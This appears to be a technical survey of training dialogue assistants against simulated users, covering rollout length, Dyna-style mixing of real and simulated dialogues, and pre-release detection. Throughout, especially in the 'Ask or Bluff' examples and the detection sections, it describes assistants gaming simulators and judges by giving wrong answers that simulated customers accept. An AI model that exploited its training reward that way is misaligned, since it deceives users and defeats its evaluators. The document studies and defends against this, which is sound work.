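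Replaying the rollouts in the physics simulator suggested why long ones can work. The model's errors often came in spikes instead of growing steadily, and a rollout could return to realistic states after a bad prediction. A longer rollout is more likely to contain a spike, but if the uncertainty penalty lowers the reward there, the remaining steps are still useful. The longer rollouts generally came with larger penalties, so these results don't support using long rollouts without safeguards.

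A simulated customer who misreads one message may recover after the assistant's next reply, but one who has forgotten which booking to change will probably stay wrong until the conversation ends.

### The edge-of-reach problem

Stopping early can also cause failures that have nothing to do with the model's accuracy. Many algorithms learn values through updates of the form

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

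Each update corrects the value of the state where a step began, using the value of the state where it ended. If a state only appears at the end of rollouts, training uses its value but never corrects it. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines an edge-of-reach state as one that some policy can reach on the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach sooner. Such a state's value may start out too high or too low. Training favours high values, so the policy heads for the overrated states, and the overestimates spread to the states that lead there.

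To isolate the problem, the researchers used a simple task in which a point moves on a flat surface. The task lasted 30 steps, the rollouts lasted 10, and the model made no errors. The policy improved at first, but eventually it headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge of its range regardless of the rewards. When the researchers supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

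They built this simple test to explain an earlier result on D4RL, where they had replaced the learned model with the physics simulator itself. "Medium" data come from a partly trained robot, and "medium-expert" data add expert behaviour:

| Task and data | Uncertainty penalty, learned model | Uncertainty penalty, perfect model | Lowest of several values, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
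| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The perfect model ruined most of the hopper and walker results because the penalty depends on model uncertainty, which fell to zero. With a learned model, the penalty had been lowering rewards far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. The last column shows the researchers' remedy, RAVL, which trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. The estimates differ most for states whose values training never corrects, so using the lowest one reduces those values most.

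Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties succeed on D4RL mainly because they happen to fix this problem, and only secondarily because they prevent the policy from exploiting model errors. The walker's estimated values support this conclusion. Model errors could explain values that high only if the predicted rewards were around $10^8$, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. If they are right, the penalties' success on D4RL is weaker evidence that they would stop an assistant from exploiting a simulated user. But Sims and colleagues also note that learned models of these robots are very accurate. Simulated users are much less accurate, so model errors probably matter more in dialogue.

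### Rollouts of several hundred steps

Longer rollouts can also reduce the harm from bad value estimates, because the estimated return multiplies $V$ by $\gamma^k$ after $k$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error in $V$ shrinks to 95% of its size after five steps, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. NEUBAY, the December 2025 algorithm by Ni and colleagues, depends on this effect because it has no uncertainty penalty to keep its value estimates low.

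A NEUBAY rollout can start at any point in a recorded attempt, and the policy receives the real history up to that point. The rollout continues until the networks disagree by more than a threshold or it reaches the task's time limit. By default, the threshold is their largest disagreement on any step in the recorded data. On nearly all the tasks with a 1,000-step limit, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

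Stopping earlier made the results much worse on both sets of running and hopping tasks:

| Rollout stops when disagreement exceeds | D4RL average | NeoRL average |
|---|---|---|
| The highest level in the data | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| The level of 99.9% of recorded steps | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| The level of 99% of recorded steps | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| The level of 90% of recorded steps | 22.5 | 16.7 |

In the failed runs, the estimated values were far above the policy's actual performance, as one would expect if errors in the value function caused the failures. The comparison somewhat favours long rollouts, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings with the highest threshold. But this tuning is unlikely to explain a fall from 80.1 to 22.5.

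Long rollouts also needed a more stable model, so the team normalised the signals inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without normalisation, predictions in one half-cheetah test diverged after about ten steps. Cutting the ensemble from 100 networks to five lowered the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 65.9.

Even so, NEUBAY wasn't the best method overall. The leading cautious algorithm averaged 83.6 on the D4RL tasks in the table and 73.3 on the NeoRL ones. In mazes, where rewards are rare and the data cover few routes, NEUBAY scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best competing model-based method. On one hopper dataset, adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. Long rollouts can therefore make a penalty unnecessary on some tasks, but not all.

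These results seem to contradict MBPO's, but two differences between the algorithms could explain this. MBPO's rollouts had a preset length, so they continued after the model's predictions had become inaccurate, whereas NEUBAY's stop when the networks disagree too much. MBPO can also correct its value function when it overrates a state, because the policy tends to visit that state in the real environment and later rollouts can start there. An offline policy can't make this correction, so it gains more from relying less on the value function. In both cases, a longer rollout adds model error and reduces the effect of value error, so the best length depends on which is larger.

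### Starting from the middle of a real conversation

Suh and colleagues suggest applying branched rollouts to dialogue. A developer would take a recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages, have the new assistant reply, and let the simulator continue for one to three turns. Their better simulators already start from real opening messages, and they describe branching at every later turn as the natural extension. A recorded conversation with five user messages would then provide five starting points instead of one.

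Some of those starting points would be hard to simulate. A prompted simulator rarely produces a customer who becomes curt after answering the same question twice, but the logs contain such customers, and a rollout can begin with one of their messages. Short rollouts are also less likely to contain a serious error. If each simulated message has a 10% chance of containing one, the chance of at least one is 19% over two messages and 41% over five. Wang and colleagues' quadratic bound also favours fewer simulated turns.

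But Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant that sees only one or two turns ahead may never learn to ask clarifying questions. Suppose a customer wants to exchange shoes that don't fit. The assistant can guess the new size or ask whether the old pair is too small or too big. A judge gives 1 point for each of the first three turns that moves the exchange forward, and a question earns nothing. On the fourth turn, the assistant gets 10 points if the right shoes are on their way. This happens 90% of the time if it asked and 50% of the time if it guessed. The expected total after each turn is:

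| Rollout stops after | Guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 1 | 0 |
| 2 turns | 2 | 1 |
| 3 turns | 3 | 2 |
| 4 turns | 8 | 11 |

With a two-turn horizon, guessing always scores higher than asking, so training teaches the assistant never to ask. This would happen even with a perfect simulator. Starting rollouts from prefixes of real conversations doesn't solve the problem. If a rollout begins after someone has already asked, the assistant can learn to use the customer's answer, but asking still loses a point and gains nothing before the rollout ends.

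Adding an estimate of future points where the conversation is cut off would solve this problem. After two turns, guessing would earn another 6 points on average, and asking another 10. Asking comes out ahead if its estimate is more than 1 point higher than the estimate for guessing, so even a rough estimate would be enough. But an estimate that doesn't account for the benefit of the customer's answer would leave guessing ahead.

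### CollabLLM's look-ahead window

The closest direct test is in CollabLLM, the assistant that Wu and colleagues trained with a prompted simulator. To score a reply, they simulated several continuations of up to $w$ more turns, applied their three-part reward to each resulting conversation, and averaged the results. They compared windows of zero to three turns on document editing. Longer windows generally gave better documents and more efficient conversations. They judged $w=2$ the best compromise between these gains and the computation needed for simulation, though the shoe example would need $w=3$.

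One of their coding examples shows how the window changes the score. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is code that includes steps the user didn't request, and the other is a question about what the user needs. A judge scoring only helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Adding efficiency and engagement to the score put the question slightly ahead, and simulating further turns greatly increased its lead, especially with two or three turns.

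The test shows the benefits of looking ahead better than it shows the risks. The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user in training and in the automatic tests, so an assistant that exploited the model's habits would still have scored well. The trial with people didn't compare windows. The training conversations were also simulated from the start, so the experiment didn't test branching from real ones.

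Wang and colleagues compared two extremes: fully simulated conversations and recorded conversations with no simulated turns. In editing, full simulation produced a worse assistant than recorded conversations when the simulator was prompted, and a slightly better one when it was fine-tuned. In mathematics, full simulation produced a better assistant with either simulator. Whether simulating more turns helps therefore seems to depend on the task and the simulator. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of intermediate lengths that starts from real conversations.

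### What dialogue training lacks

Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method behind many of these assistants, doesn't learn a value function, so a developer who cuts conversations short needs another way to estimate the value of the missing turns. Training a value function could bring back the edge-of-reach problem in an extreme form. If a state is the full text of a conversation, a rollout that ends after three new turns almost always ends in a state that no shorter rollout could have reached, because no recorded conversation contains the same new replies. The value function would have to generalise from similar conversations, and nobody has shown how well that would work.

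Longer rollouts don't gradually reduce this dependence as they do in NEUBAY. Wang and colleagues' objective, for instance, has no discount, so a final score counts fully no matter how many turns away it is. An error in the value estimate therefore keeps its full size until the rollout reaches the end of the conversation.

A judge could instead predict how an unfinished conversation will turn out. Its errors wouldn't feed back into its own training, so they couldn't grow as the walker's values did, but the assistant could still learn to end rollouts at points the judge overrates. Developers could check the judge by cutting recorded conversations short and comparing its predictions with what happened next. But those conversations continued with the old assistant, so the judge could pass this check and still be wrong about how they would continue with the new one.

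The real prefixes have a similar weakness. Suppose that at each turn the new assistant has a 70% chance of replying much as the old one did. A prefix with four assistant replies then has only a $0.7^4=24\%$ chance of resembling the new assistant's own conversations. Wang and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor that makes a small error early. A real student would probably point it out or become confused, but if the logs contain only good tutoring, no recorded prefix lets the assistant practise recovering from its own mistake. Opening messages don't have this problem, since the user writes them before any assistant has replied.

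Conversations have the advantage of being shorter than robot tasks. Suh and colleagues' limit of five turns covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat. A developer could therefore start rollouts from prefixes of real conversations and run each one to the end, without needing a value estimate. Rollouts from opening messages would be long enough for the benefits of early questions to appear. Rollouts from later messages would need only a turn or two of simulation and would expose the assistant to real users who are already confused or annoyed. The long rollouts would still depend on the simulator's accuracy over several turns, and Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator mattered most in long conversations.

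## How much simulated experience can be mixed with real conversations?

No published experiment gives a ratio that is safe in general. In film-ticket experiments from 2018, training on about ten simulated dialogues for every real one helped the assistant in one paper and ruined it in two others. The ratio seems to matter less than whether the simulator kept learning from new real conversations. Retraining the simulator is probably also the best use of real conversations for today's language-model assistants, because they learn little directly from old conversations with the usual training methods.

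### Deep Dyna-Q

In Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the learner uses each real experience to update both its policy and a model of the environment. The model then generates simulated experience, which the learner also uses to update its policy. Researchers call this step planning.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Dyna-Q*, applied the scheme to an assistant that books cinema tickets. The assistant chose its replies from a fixed list of codes, such as a request for the name of the theatre. The simulator, which they call the world model, took the state of the conversation and the assistant's last action. It predicted the user's next action, the reward and whether the conversation was over, so it was simulator and judge in one. After some initial training on 280 human conversations, each round had three steps:

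1. The assistant holds a conversation with a real user, and the policy learns from stored real experience.
2. The world model trains on the same store of real experience.
3. The assistant holds $K$ conversations with the world model, and the policy learns from those.

With $K=10$, one conversation in 11 is real, or about 9%.

In the main experiments, the "real" user was itself a simulator, a rule-based program. This let the team test each version on 2,000 dialogues in each of five runs. The success rates were:

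| Training | Round 100 | Round 200 | Round 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dialogues only | 42.6% | 53.1% | 64.8% |
| $K=10$, world model updated | 66.2% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| $K=10$, world model frozen | 58.8% | 62.0% | 64.1% |
| Ten times as many real dialogues | 79.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% |

The frozen world model helped the assistant at first, but by round 300 it was no better than having no simulator. The updated model kept helping, and at round 300 it provided about 70% of the improvement that ten times as many real dialogues would have brought.

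The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of freezing the world model, though. The model first learned from human conversations, then had to simulate a rule-based program that behaves differently from people. Updating it therefore corrected for a change in the user as well as changes in the assistant. A developer whose logs come from the same kind of customers the assistant will serve would only need to correct for changes in the assistant.

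Peng and colleagues also trained five versions of the assistant with people, in two runs of 150 conversations each. Participants were given a booking to make, could give up at any time, and reported at the end whether the assistant had succeeded. At round 100, the version with $K=10$ succeeded 55.6% of the time, and the version without simulated dialogues never succeeded. At round 150, they succeeded 64.2% and 40.8% of the time. This is good evidence that simulated dialogues can speed up learning from people, although two runs per version is very few. No version had a frozen world model, so the trial doesn't show how much updating the world model mattered.

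### The same method in three papers

Two follow-up papers from 2018 repeated the film-ticket experiment with the same rule-based kind of "real" user. Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, added a filter for simulated dialogues and called the result D3Q. Wu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q*, had the mix of real and simulated dialogues adjust itself during training. Both also reran plain Deep Dyna-Q for comparison, with very different results from the original. Each cell gives the success rate at round 100 and then at round 300:

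| Training | Peng and colleagues | Su, Li and colleagues | Wu, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dialogues only | 43% → 65% | 45% → 79% | 29% → 77% |
| $K=5$ | 61% → 74% | 55% → 81% | 62% → 75% |
| $K=10$ | 66% → 78% | 57% → 48% | 68% → 37% |
| $K=5$, frozen | 55% → 69% | 59% → 23% | – |
| $K=10$, frozen | 59% → 64% | 35% → 0% | – |
| D3Q, $K=5$ | – | 75% → 72% | – |
| D3Q, $K=10$ | – | 63% → 67% | – |
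| Self-adjusting mix | – | – | 52% → 78% |

The two papers' results differ most for the frozen world model with $K=5$. Between rounds 100 and 200, the success rate with this model fell from 58.7% to 16.7% in the D3Q paper but rose from 55.4% to 66.6% in the original paper.

A likely reason for the difference is that Peng and colleagues reduced $K$ late in training, after about round 150 in one set of experiments. They had found that poor simulated dialogues do little harm to an assistant early in training but hurt one that is already good. Su, Li and colleagues kept $K$ fixed, and their assistant collapsed at about the stage when Peng and colleagues would have been reducing it. Their set-up also stored up to five times as much simulated experience as real experience when $K=5$, whereas the original stored equal amounts. The different meaning of $K$ can't be the cause, because $K=5$ in both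 follow-up papers means four simulated dialogues per real one, slightly fewer than in the original.

The D3Q paper is also unclear about the frozen world model's initial weights. It describes the model as pre-trained on human conversations, but elsewhere says that all the networks started with random weights. A model frozen at random weights would give the assistant meaningless simulated experience to learn from.

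The D3Q figures come from three runs with 50 test dialogues each, so they are much less precise than the original figures. The 42-point fall is too large to come from chance variation in the test dialogues, but one run that failed completely could have lowered the three-run average by about 20 points.

The collapse looks like simulator exploitation. The frozen model supplied both the user's replies and the reward, so an assistant could have learned to produce dialogues that the model wrongly scored as successful bookings. But unstable value learning could have produced the same curve, and neither paper reports how much reward the frozen model was predicting as real success fell.

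### Keeping only realistic dialogues

Like the detector that Zhu and colleagues used, D3Q's discriminator estimates the probability that a dialogue came from a real user. It trains on equal numbers of real and simulated dialogues, and keeps training as the world model improves. The assistant learns from a simulated dialogue only if it scores between 0.45 and 0.55, where the discriminator can barely distinguish real dialogues from simulated ones. The world model generates dialogues until enough have passed.

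The filter helped most with $K=10$, where plain Deep Dyna-Q did worst. At round 300, the assistant succeeded 67% of the time with the filter and 48% without it. With $K=5$, the filter helped early on, but by round 300 the filtered assistant (D3Q) was behind both plain Deep Dyna-Q and the assistant trained only on real dialogues. People who tried the assistants also succeeded more often with D3Q, but they used the versions from round 100, when its lead was large.

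It isn't clear that the filter worked by picking out realistic dialogues. When Su, Li and colleagues left the discriminator untrained, so that it couldn't recognise realistic dialogues, the assistant with $K=10$ reached 74% at round 300, slightly more than with a trained discriminator.

There is also a problem with the rule itself, which the Ask or Bluff example brings out. Suppose the discriminator is perfect and can tell when an answer is wrong. For each kind of Bluff conversation, its score is the real frequency divided by the sum of the real and simulated frequencies:

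| Bluff conversation | Simulated | Real | Score | Kept by D3Q's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.14 | No |
| Wrong answer, rejected | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.69 | No |

The rule removes the customers who are too easily fooled, as it should, but it also removes those who object, because real customers object more often than simulated ones do. Only successful Bluff conversations remain, so Bluff's estimated acceptance rate rises from 0.76 to 1.0. The filter therefore makes exploitation worse. Keeping every conversation with a discriminator score above 0.45 would give $0.40/0.64=0.625$, which is low enough for Ask to win. It would be better to keep every conversation and weight it by its discriminator score divided by one minus that score, which gives exactly 0.46, Bluff's true acceptance rate. Real discriminators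 are far from perfect, but the example shows that selecting conversations that are individually realistic can produce a set that is unrealistic as a whole.

The self-adjusting mix uses a one-sided cut-off of this kind. A network called the switcher scores each turn for realism and averages the scores over the dialogue. The assistant keeps practising with the world model until a dialogue scores below the threshold, then returns to a real user. If 90% of simulated dialogues pass, the assistant gets an average of nine passing dialogues for each real one, and if 50% pass, it gets one. The assistant therefore uses the world model less if its dialogues become less realistic as the assistant changes, and there is no need to choose $K$ in advance.

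Wu, Li and colleagues also had the world model simulate the kinds of booking that the assistant most often failed. At round 200, their assistant succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 67% for training on real dialogues alone. By round 300 the lead had shrunk to one point (78% against 77%), well within the noise of 150 test dialogues. In a test with people at round 150, the self-adjusting version again did best. The method seems to reduce the number of real conversations needed early in training without making the final assistant much better.

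These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the policy networks had a single hidden layer of 80 units and the task had 16 kinds of information to exchange. Research on the method has continued. For example, *Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q* (Niu, Ito and Nose, 2024) rewards the assistant for exploring unfamiliar states, but it also used a cinema-ticket task.

### Ratios in simulated robotics

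Offline robot-learning algorithms set the mix with a real-data ratio, the share of real experience in each training batch. These ratios vary widely, and researchers have done little testing of them.

MOPO, the method with an uncertainty penalty, takes 5% of each batch from the recorded data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues tested this choice by removing the real data from MBPO, the same algorithm without the penalty. The 5% share made no clear difference in this test. MBPO scored higher without real data on six of the 12 D4RL tasks, and on nine of the 12 its score was within one standard deviation of the version with 5%.

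COMBO draws half of each batch from the recorded data, except on two of the walker tasks, where it draws 80%. Yu, Kumar and colleagues compared these two settings on two datasets and found that raising the share of recorded data from 50% to 80% increased the walker's score from 70.9 to 81.9 but lowered the hopper's from 97.2 to 93.8.

Their theory gives a rough reason for the difference. With $f$ as the real share, the possible loss of performance contains

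$$f\times(\text{error from having little data})+(1-f)\times(\text{error in the learned model})$$

A developer should therefore rely on the model if it is accurate and there are few recordings, and on the recordings if there are many and the model is poor. Taken literally, for a fixed policy and without the term for COMBO's own caution, this expression is lowest at $f=0$ or $f=1$, so it doesn't explain why a half-and-half mix would ever be best.

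The original MBPO paper gives no ratio for mixing simulated and real experience. In its published procedure, the policy learns only from the model's rollouts, though every rollout starts from a real state. Janner and colleagues could generate 400 short rollouts for each real step because they kept collecting real data and refitting the model. With the model, their four-legged robot learned as much from 300,000 real steps as it did from 3 million with the underlying algorithm alone.

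Later work found that this success depends heavily on the benchmark. The MBPO results came from simulated robots in OpenAI Gym. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tested MBPO on a different collection of simulated robots, the DeepMind Control Suite. In two tasks where a robot has to stand up, a larger share of simulated data in each batch produced a worse final policy. According to *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), the 2024 paper found that any amount of simulated data made training collapse in the Control Suite tasks, though the same algorithm worked in Gym. Fixes to the underlying learning algorithm didn't help, which suggests that the simulated data was the cause. There is little reason to copy a mix into dialogue if it can't be relied on even across different sets of simulated robots.

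### What a small real share can correct

Deep Dyna-Q, MOPO and COMBO all learn value functions, and they can do so from any record of a state, an action, a reward and what happened next, whichever policy chose the action. For example, a customer's rejection of a wrong answer is still evidence about customers after the assistant that gave the answer has been replaced. Real records can therefore move the value estimates closer to the truth wherever real and simulated experience disagree.

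How strong is the pull? If a share $f$ of the Bluff examples is real, the estimated value of Bluff is roughly

$$0.46f+0.76(1-f)=0.76-0.30f$$

Bluff's value is below Ask's 0.70 only if $f$ exceeds 20%. Suppose the current assistant always bluffs and holds one real conversation for every ten simulated ones. The real share $f$ is then 9% and Bluff's value is 0.73, so the assistant keeps bluffing. It would stop only with three or fewer simulated conversations per real one.

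Old logs are less effective at correcting the simulator's errors. If the old assistant bluffed in 10% of conversations and the new one always does, a batch that is half real contains one real Bluff example for every ten simulated ones, so the value is again 0.73. More than 71% of the batch would have to be real. COMBO can work with a smaller share of real data because it also lowers the value of behaviour that is more common in the rollouts than in the data.

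Mixing in a small share of real conversations can't offset a large simulator error. But training the simulator on those conversations can correct it, which improves every simulated conversation. This fits the original Deep Dyna-Q results, where real dialogues helped the policy much more when the world model also learned from them.

### Why old conversations help language models less

Most of the language-model assistants in recent experiments are trained with on-policy methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization, which learn from conversations the current assistant has just produced. Logged conversations are unsuitable for this training because another assistant wrote the replies.

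Developers can correct for the difference by weighting each old reply by the new assistant's probability of writing it, divided by the old assistant's probability. This requires a record of the old probabilities, but ordinary chat logs contain only the words. *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) describes a general procedure, not specific to language models, in which the learner stores these probabilities along with the experience.

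Even when the probabilities are known, the weights soon become unusable. If the new assistant gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability 5% higher than the old one did, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, and if each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. A handful of replies would dominate training. Limiting the weights avoids this, but it also limits how much the assistant can learn from replies it would rarely write itself.

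Fresh conversations with the current assistant don't have this problem, at least until the next few updates change the assistant. But the method compares several conversations that start from the same point, and a real customer has each conversation only once. The developer would have to compare different customers with different requests, which makes the scores much noisier.

Real conversations can still help indirectly, by supplying starting points for rollouts and by training the simulator.

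### Retraining the simulator as the assistant changes

Janner and colleagues give a simple estimate of how much less accurate a fixed model becomes as the policy changes:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}\approx\varepsilon_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon_\pi\times\text{slope}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}$ is the error on the data that trained the model, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is how far the policy has moved since then, and the slope measures how quickly the error grows. With an initial error of 0.05, a slope of 0.5 and a policy change of 0.2, the error triples to 0.15. Collecting data with the current policy and refitting the model brings $\varepsilon_\pi$ back to zero.

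For an assistant, each round would go like this:

1. Pause training and let a limited number of people use the current assistant.
2. Fine-tune the simulator on their messages together with the old logs.
3. Train the assistant against the new simulator, and stop before it has changed too much.
4. Repeat with the updated assistant.

The new conversations contain the behaviour that training has been reinforcing, so they are very informative about exploitation. If the shop's assistant has learned to bluff every time, 500 conversations contain about 300 wrong answers, and real customers accept about 30 of them. The estimated acceptance rate falls from 60% to about 10%, with a standard error of less than 2 points. In the next round Bluff scores about 0.46, and training favours Ask. A few dozen conversations would be enough to reverse the choice, because the simulator only has to learn that customers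 accept fewer than half of wrong answers.

A large language model is harder to update with new conversations than a table of frequencies. Suh and colleagues fitted their simulator to about 269,000 conversations, so 1,000 new ones would be less than 0.4% of the combined data. The developer would probably have to give the new conversations extra weight, which could make the simulator worse at predicting how people behave in other situations.

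The cost of real conversations depends mostly on where they come from. If each one takes ten minutes and participants earn \$15 an hour, a round of 1,000 conversations costs \$2,500. Suh and colleagues' training runs used around 100,000 simulated conversations, so three such rounds would add 3% to the number of conversations. A company with a live product could use conversations with its customers instead of paying participants, but those customers would be talking to an assistant that may have just learned to bluff. Each round also takes computing power to fine-tune the simulator and time for people to use the assistant.

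Recent published experiments tend not to retrain the simulator on fresh conversations. Phan and colleagues freeze MIMESIS before they train an assistant with it. Zhu and colleagues retrain their simulator over several rounds, but against a fixed set of real conversations and without training an assistant. Other systems from 2025 and 2026 may retrain their simulators on fresh conversations, and a company could easily do so without publishing it. But the direct evidence that this works in dialogue still comes from the cinema-ticket experiments.

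Retraining does little to correct the simulator when it underrates good replies, because once the assistant stops using those replies, new conversations contain no examples of them. Peng and colleagues raise this problem at the end of their paper and suggest that the assistant should sometimes try actions because they might improve the world model. With real customers, a developer could do this by having the assistant make a few harmless but unusual offers in each round.

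## How can developers detect exploitation before release?

Developers can catch some exploitation with little effort by testing the assistant with simulated users and judges that were not used in training. If its score drops, the gains depended on the training set-up. Even if the score holds up, the assistant may still fail with people, because different simulators share many errors. Developers therefore also need to run a trial with people, measuring what happened to the users as well as which assistant they preferred.

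### Changing the simulator, then the judge

Developers can run the trained assistant with both the training simulator and a held-out simulator, score every conversation with the training judge, and rescore the same transcripts with a new judge. They then repeat this with the untrained assistant and compare the gains from training rather than the raw scores, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy whichever assistant they talk to.

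Suppose training raised two assistants' scores by 20 points out of 100. These invented gains show how differently the two could turn out:

| Simulated user | Assistant A, training judge | Assistant A, new judge | Assistant B, training judge | Assistant B, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | +20 | +18 | +20 | +5 |
| Held-out simulator | +6 | +5 | +19 | +4 |

Assistant A loses most of its gain when the simulator changes but not when the judge changes, which is consistent with simulator exploitation. Assistant B loses its gain only when the judge changes, so it has probably learned to exploit the training judge. If an assistant lost its gain when either one changed, it might depend on the two together. For example, it might get the simulated user to thank it, which the judge counts as success.

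Assistant A's result could also be a failure to transfer. The developer can check this by comparing how real and simulated users react to the suspicious reply, as Huang did.

Assistant B's result is only as reliable as the new judge. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of whole conversations with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.68 for casual chat but only 0.22 to 0.27 on three sets of task-oriented dialogues. If the judge's ratings correlate this weakly with human ratings, people should score a sample of the transcripts before the developer draws any conclusions.

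### Choosing held-out simulators

A held-out simulator built on the same base model as the training simulator is likely to share its errors. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant exploits its training simulator. A related held-out simulator shares the exploited error 80% of the time, an unrelated one shares it 40% of the time, and a sound assistant always passes. After a pass, the chance of exploitation is

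$$\text{related: }\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7}\approx26\%\qquad\text{unrelated: }\frac{0.3\times0.4}{0.3\times0.4+0.7}\approx15\%$$

Passing the test with a related simulator therefore tells the developer very little.

These percentages are invented, but simulators from the same model family did tend to behave most alike in a comparison of 24 simulators in coding and writing conversations (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*). UserLM differed most from the rest. Developers could use the same comparison to pick held-out simulators that behave unlike the one used in training.

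Using several model families is of limited help because different families can make the same errors. In *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), six language models from four families predicted how people in 12 countries answered 60 survey questions. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Although the study used survey answers rather than dialogue, it also shows why comparisons are safer than absolute scores. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so comparing countries cancelled it out.

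Comparing two assistants with the same simulator similarly cancels its errors if it is equally lenient with both. When one assistant exploits the simulator, it benefits more from that leniency, so the errors don't cancel. In the Ask or Bluff example, a held-out simulator that also accepted 60% of wrong answers would still put Bluff six points ahead.

Testing with deliberately difficult simulated users also helps. Mayr and colleagues had GPT-4o play personas designed to push a chatbot to its limits, and these exposed breakdowns more effectively than ordinary personas did. However, a failure with such a user may only mean that the user was unreasonable.

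Once a developer uses a held-out simulator's scores to choose between versions of the assistant, that simulator is no longer held out. The chosen version's score then tends to overstate its quality, because a version can win partly through errors in its favor. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Developers should reserve one simulator and one judge for a single test at the end.

### Warning signs during training

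Developers can run a smaller version of this test every few hundred updates and look for four changes:

| Warning sign | How to compute it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises with the training simulator and falls with a held-out one | Score both on the same user goals with the same judge | The held-out simulator handles new replies badly |
| Simulated users become less human-like | Compare their messages with those in real conversations | Real users would also write differently to a changed assistant |
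| Conversations end earlier | Count turns, separately for completed and failed tasks | The assistant has become more efficient |
| Simulated users agree more | Count conversations where the user accepts an answer that an independent check marks wrong | Real users might accept it too |

The reward gap is the most direct of these. Suppose the held-out simulator in the shop example reacts as real customers do. Once the assistant bluffs in a quarter of conversations, it scores 0.715 with the training simulator and 0.64 with the held-out one. With 400 conversations per simulator, that difference is more than twice its standard error. The training score has risen by less than one point since the assistant bluffed in 10% of conversations, so developers could not detect the problem from that score alone.

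When developers can check answers independently, the rate at which simulated users accept wrong answers is a clear signal of exploitation. In the same shop example, the share of conversations in which a simulated customer accepts a wrong answer rises from 3.6% to 36% as the assistant goes from bluffing 10% of the time to always bluffing. Overall acceptance rises only from 70.6% to 76%.

It's harder to measure whether simulated users are becoming less human-like. A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones can be too accurate to serve as an alarm. In *ConvApparel*, one was right 99% of the time, and even a simple one based on single words and word pairs reached 92%. The better classifier gave simulated conversations an average score of 0.004, where 1 means certainly human, so the score has almost no room to fall during training. A classifier can also miss simulators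 it wasn't trained on. One trained only on a prompted simulator mistook 96% of a fine-tuned simulator's conversations for human ones.

Reading a few transcripts isn't a good way to detect exploitation. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They mistook the simulated session for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

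Simple statistics leave more room for change. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* combines ten measures of language into one score:

$$1-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\frac{\text{simulated}_m}{\text{real}_m}-1\right|$$

If simulated messages were 20% longer than real ones and used a 10% smaller vocabulary, the score on these two measures would be 0.85. A developer could compute this score for each version of the assistant and look for a decline.

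In the same paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real users' reactions in WildChat, and about 14% were criticism and 1.3% were praise. Simulated users often start far from this baseline. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that they are more easily satisfied than real users and give much more positive feedback. Changes in the rates of criticism and praise during training are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

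A possible fifth warning sign, based on work in robotics, is the distance between the assistant's conversations and the simulator's training data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators that predicted held-out recordings accurately but were useless for training. The recordings contained no falls, so policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes. In a physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. During the learned simulations, the failed policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original authors' policy.

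A developer could convert each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the distance to the nearest logged conversation. No published study seems to have tested whether this distance, or most of the other signs, gives useful warning of exploitation in dialogue.

### Do simulator benchmarks predict anything?

Some benchmarks show that simulated users can tell good assistants from bad ones, which isn't the same as being safe to train on. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models for maths tutoring or for writing a document. The participants rated the assistants from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each participant with the same assistant, and a GPT-4o judge rated the simulated conversation. The table gives rank correlations between the human and simulated ratings, using the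 best kind of simulator for each task:

| Ratings compared for | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Each assistant at each difficulty or document type (27 groups) | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Each assistant (9) | 0.88 | 0.37 |

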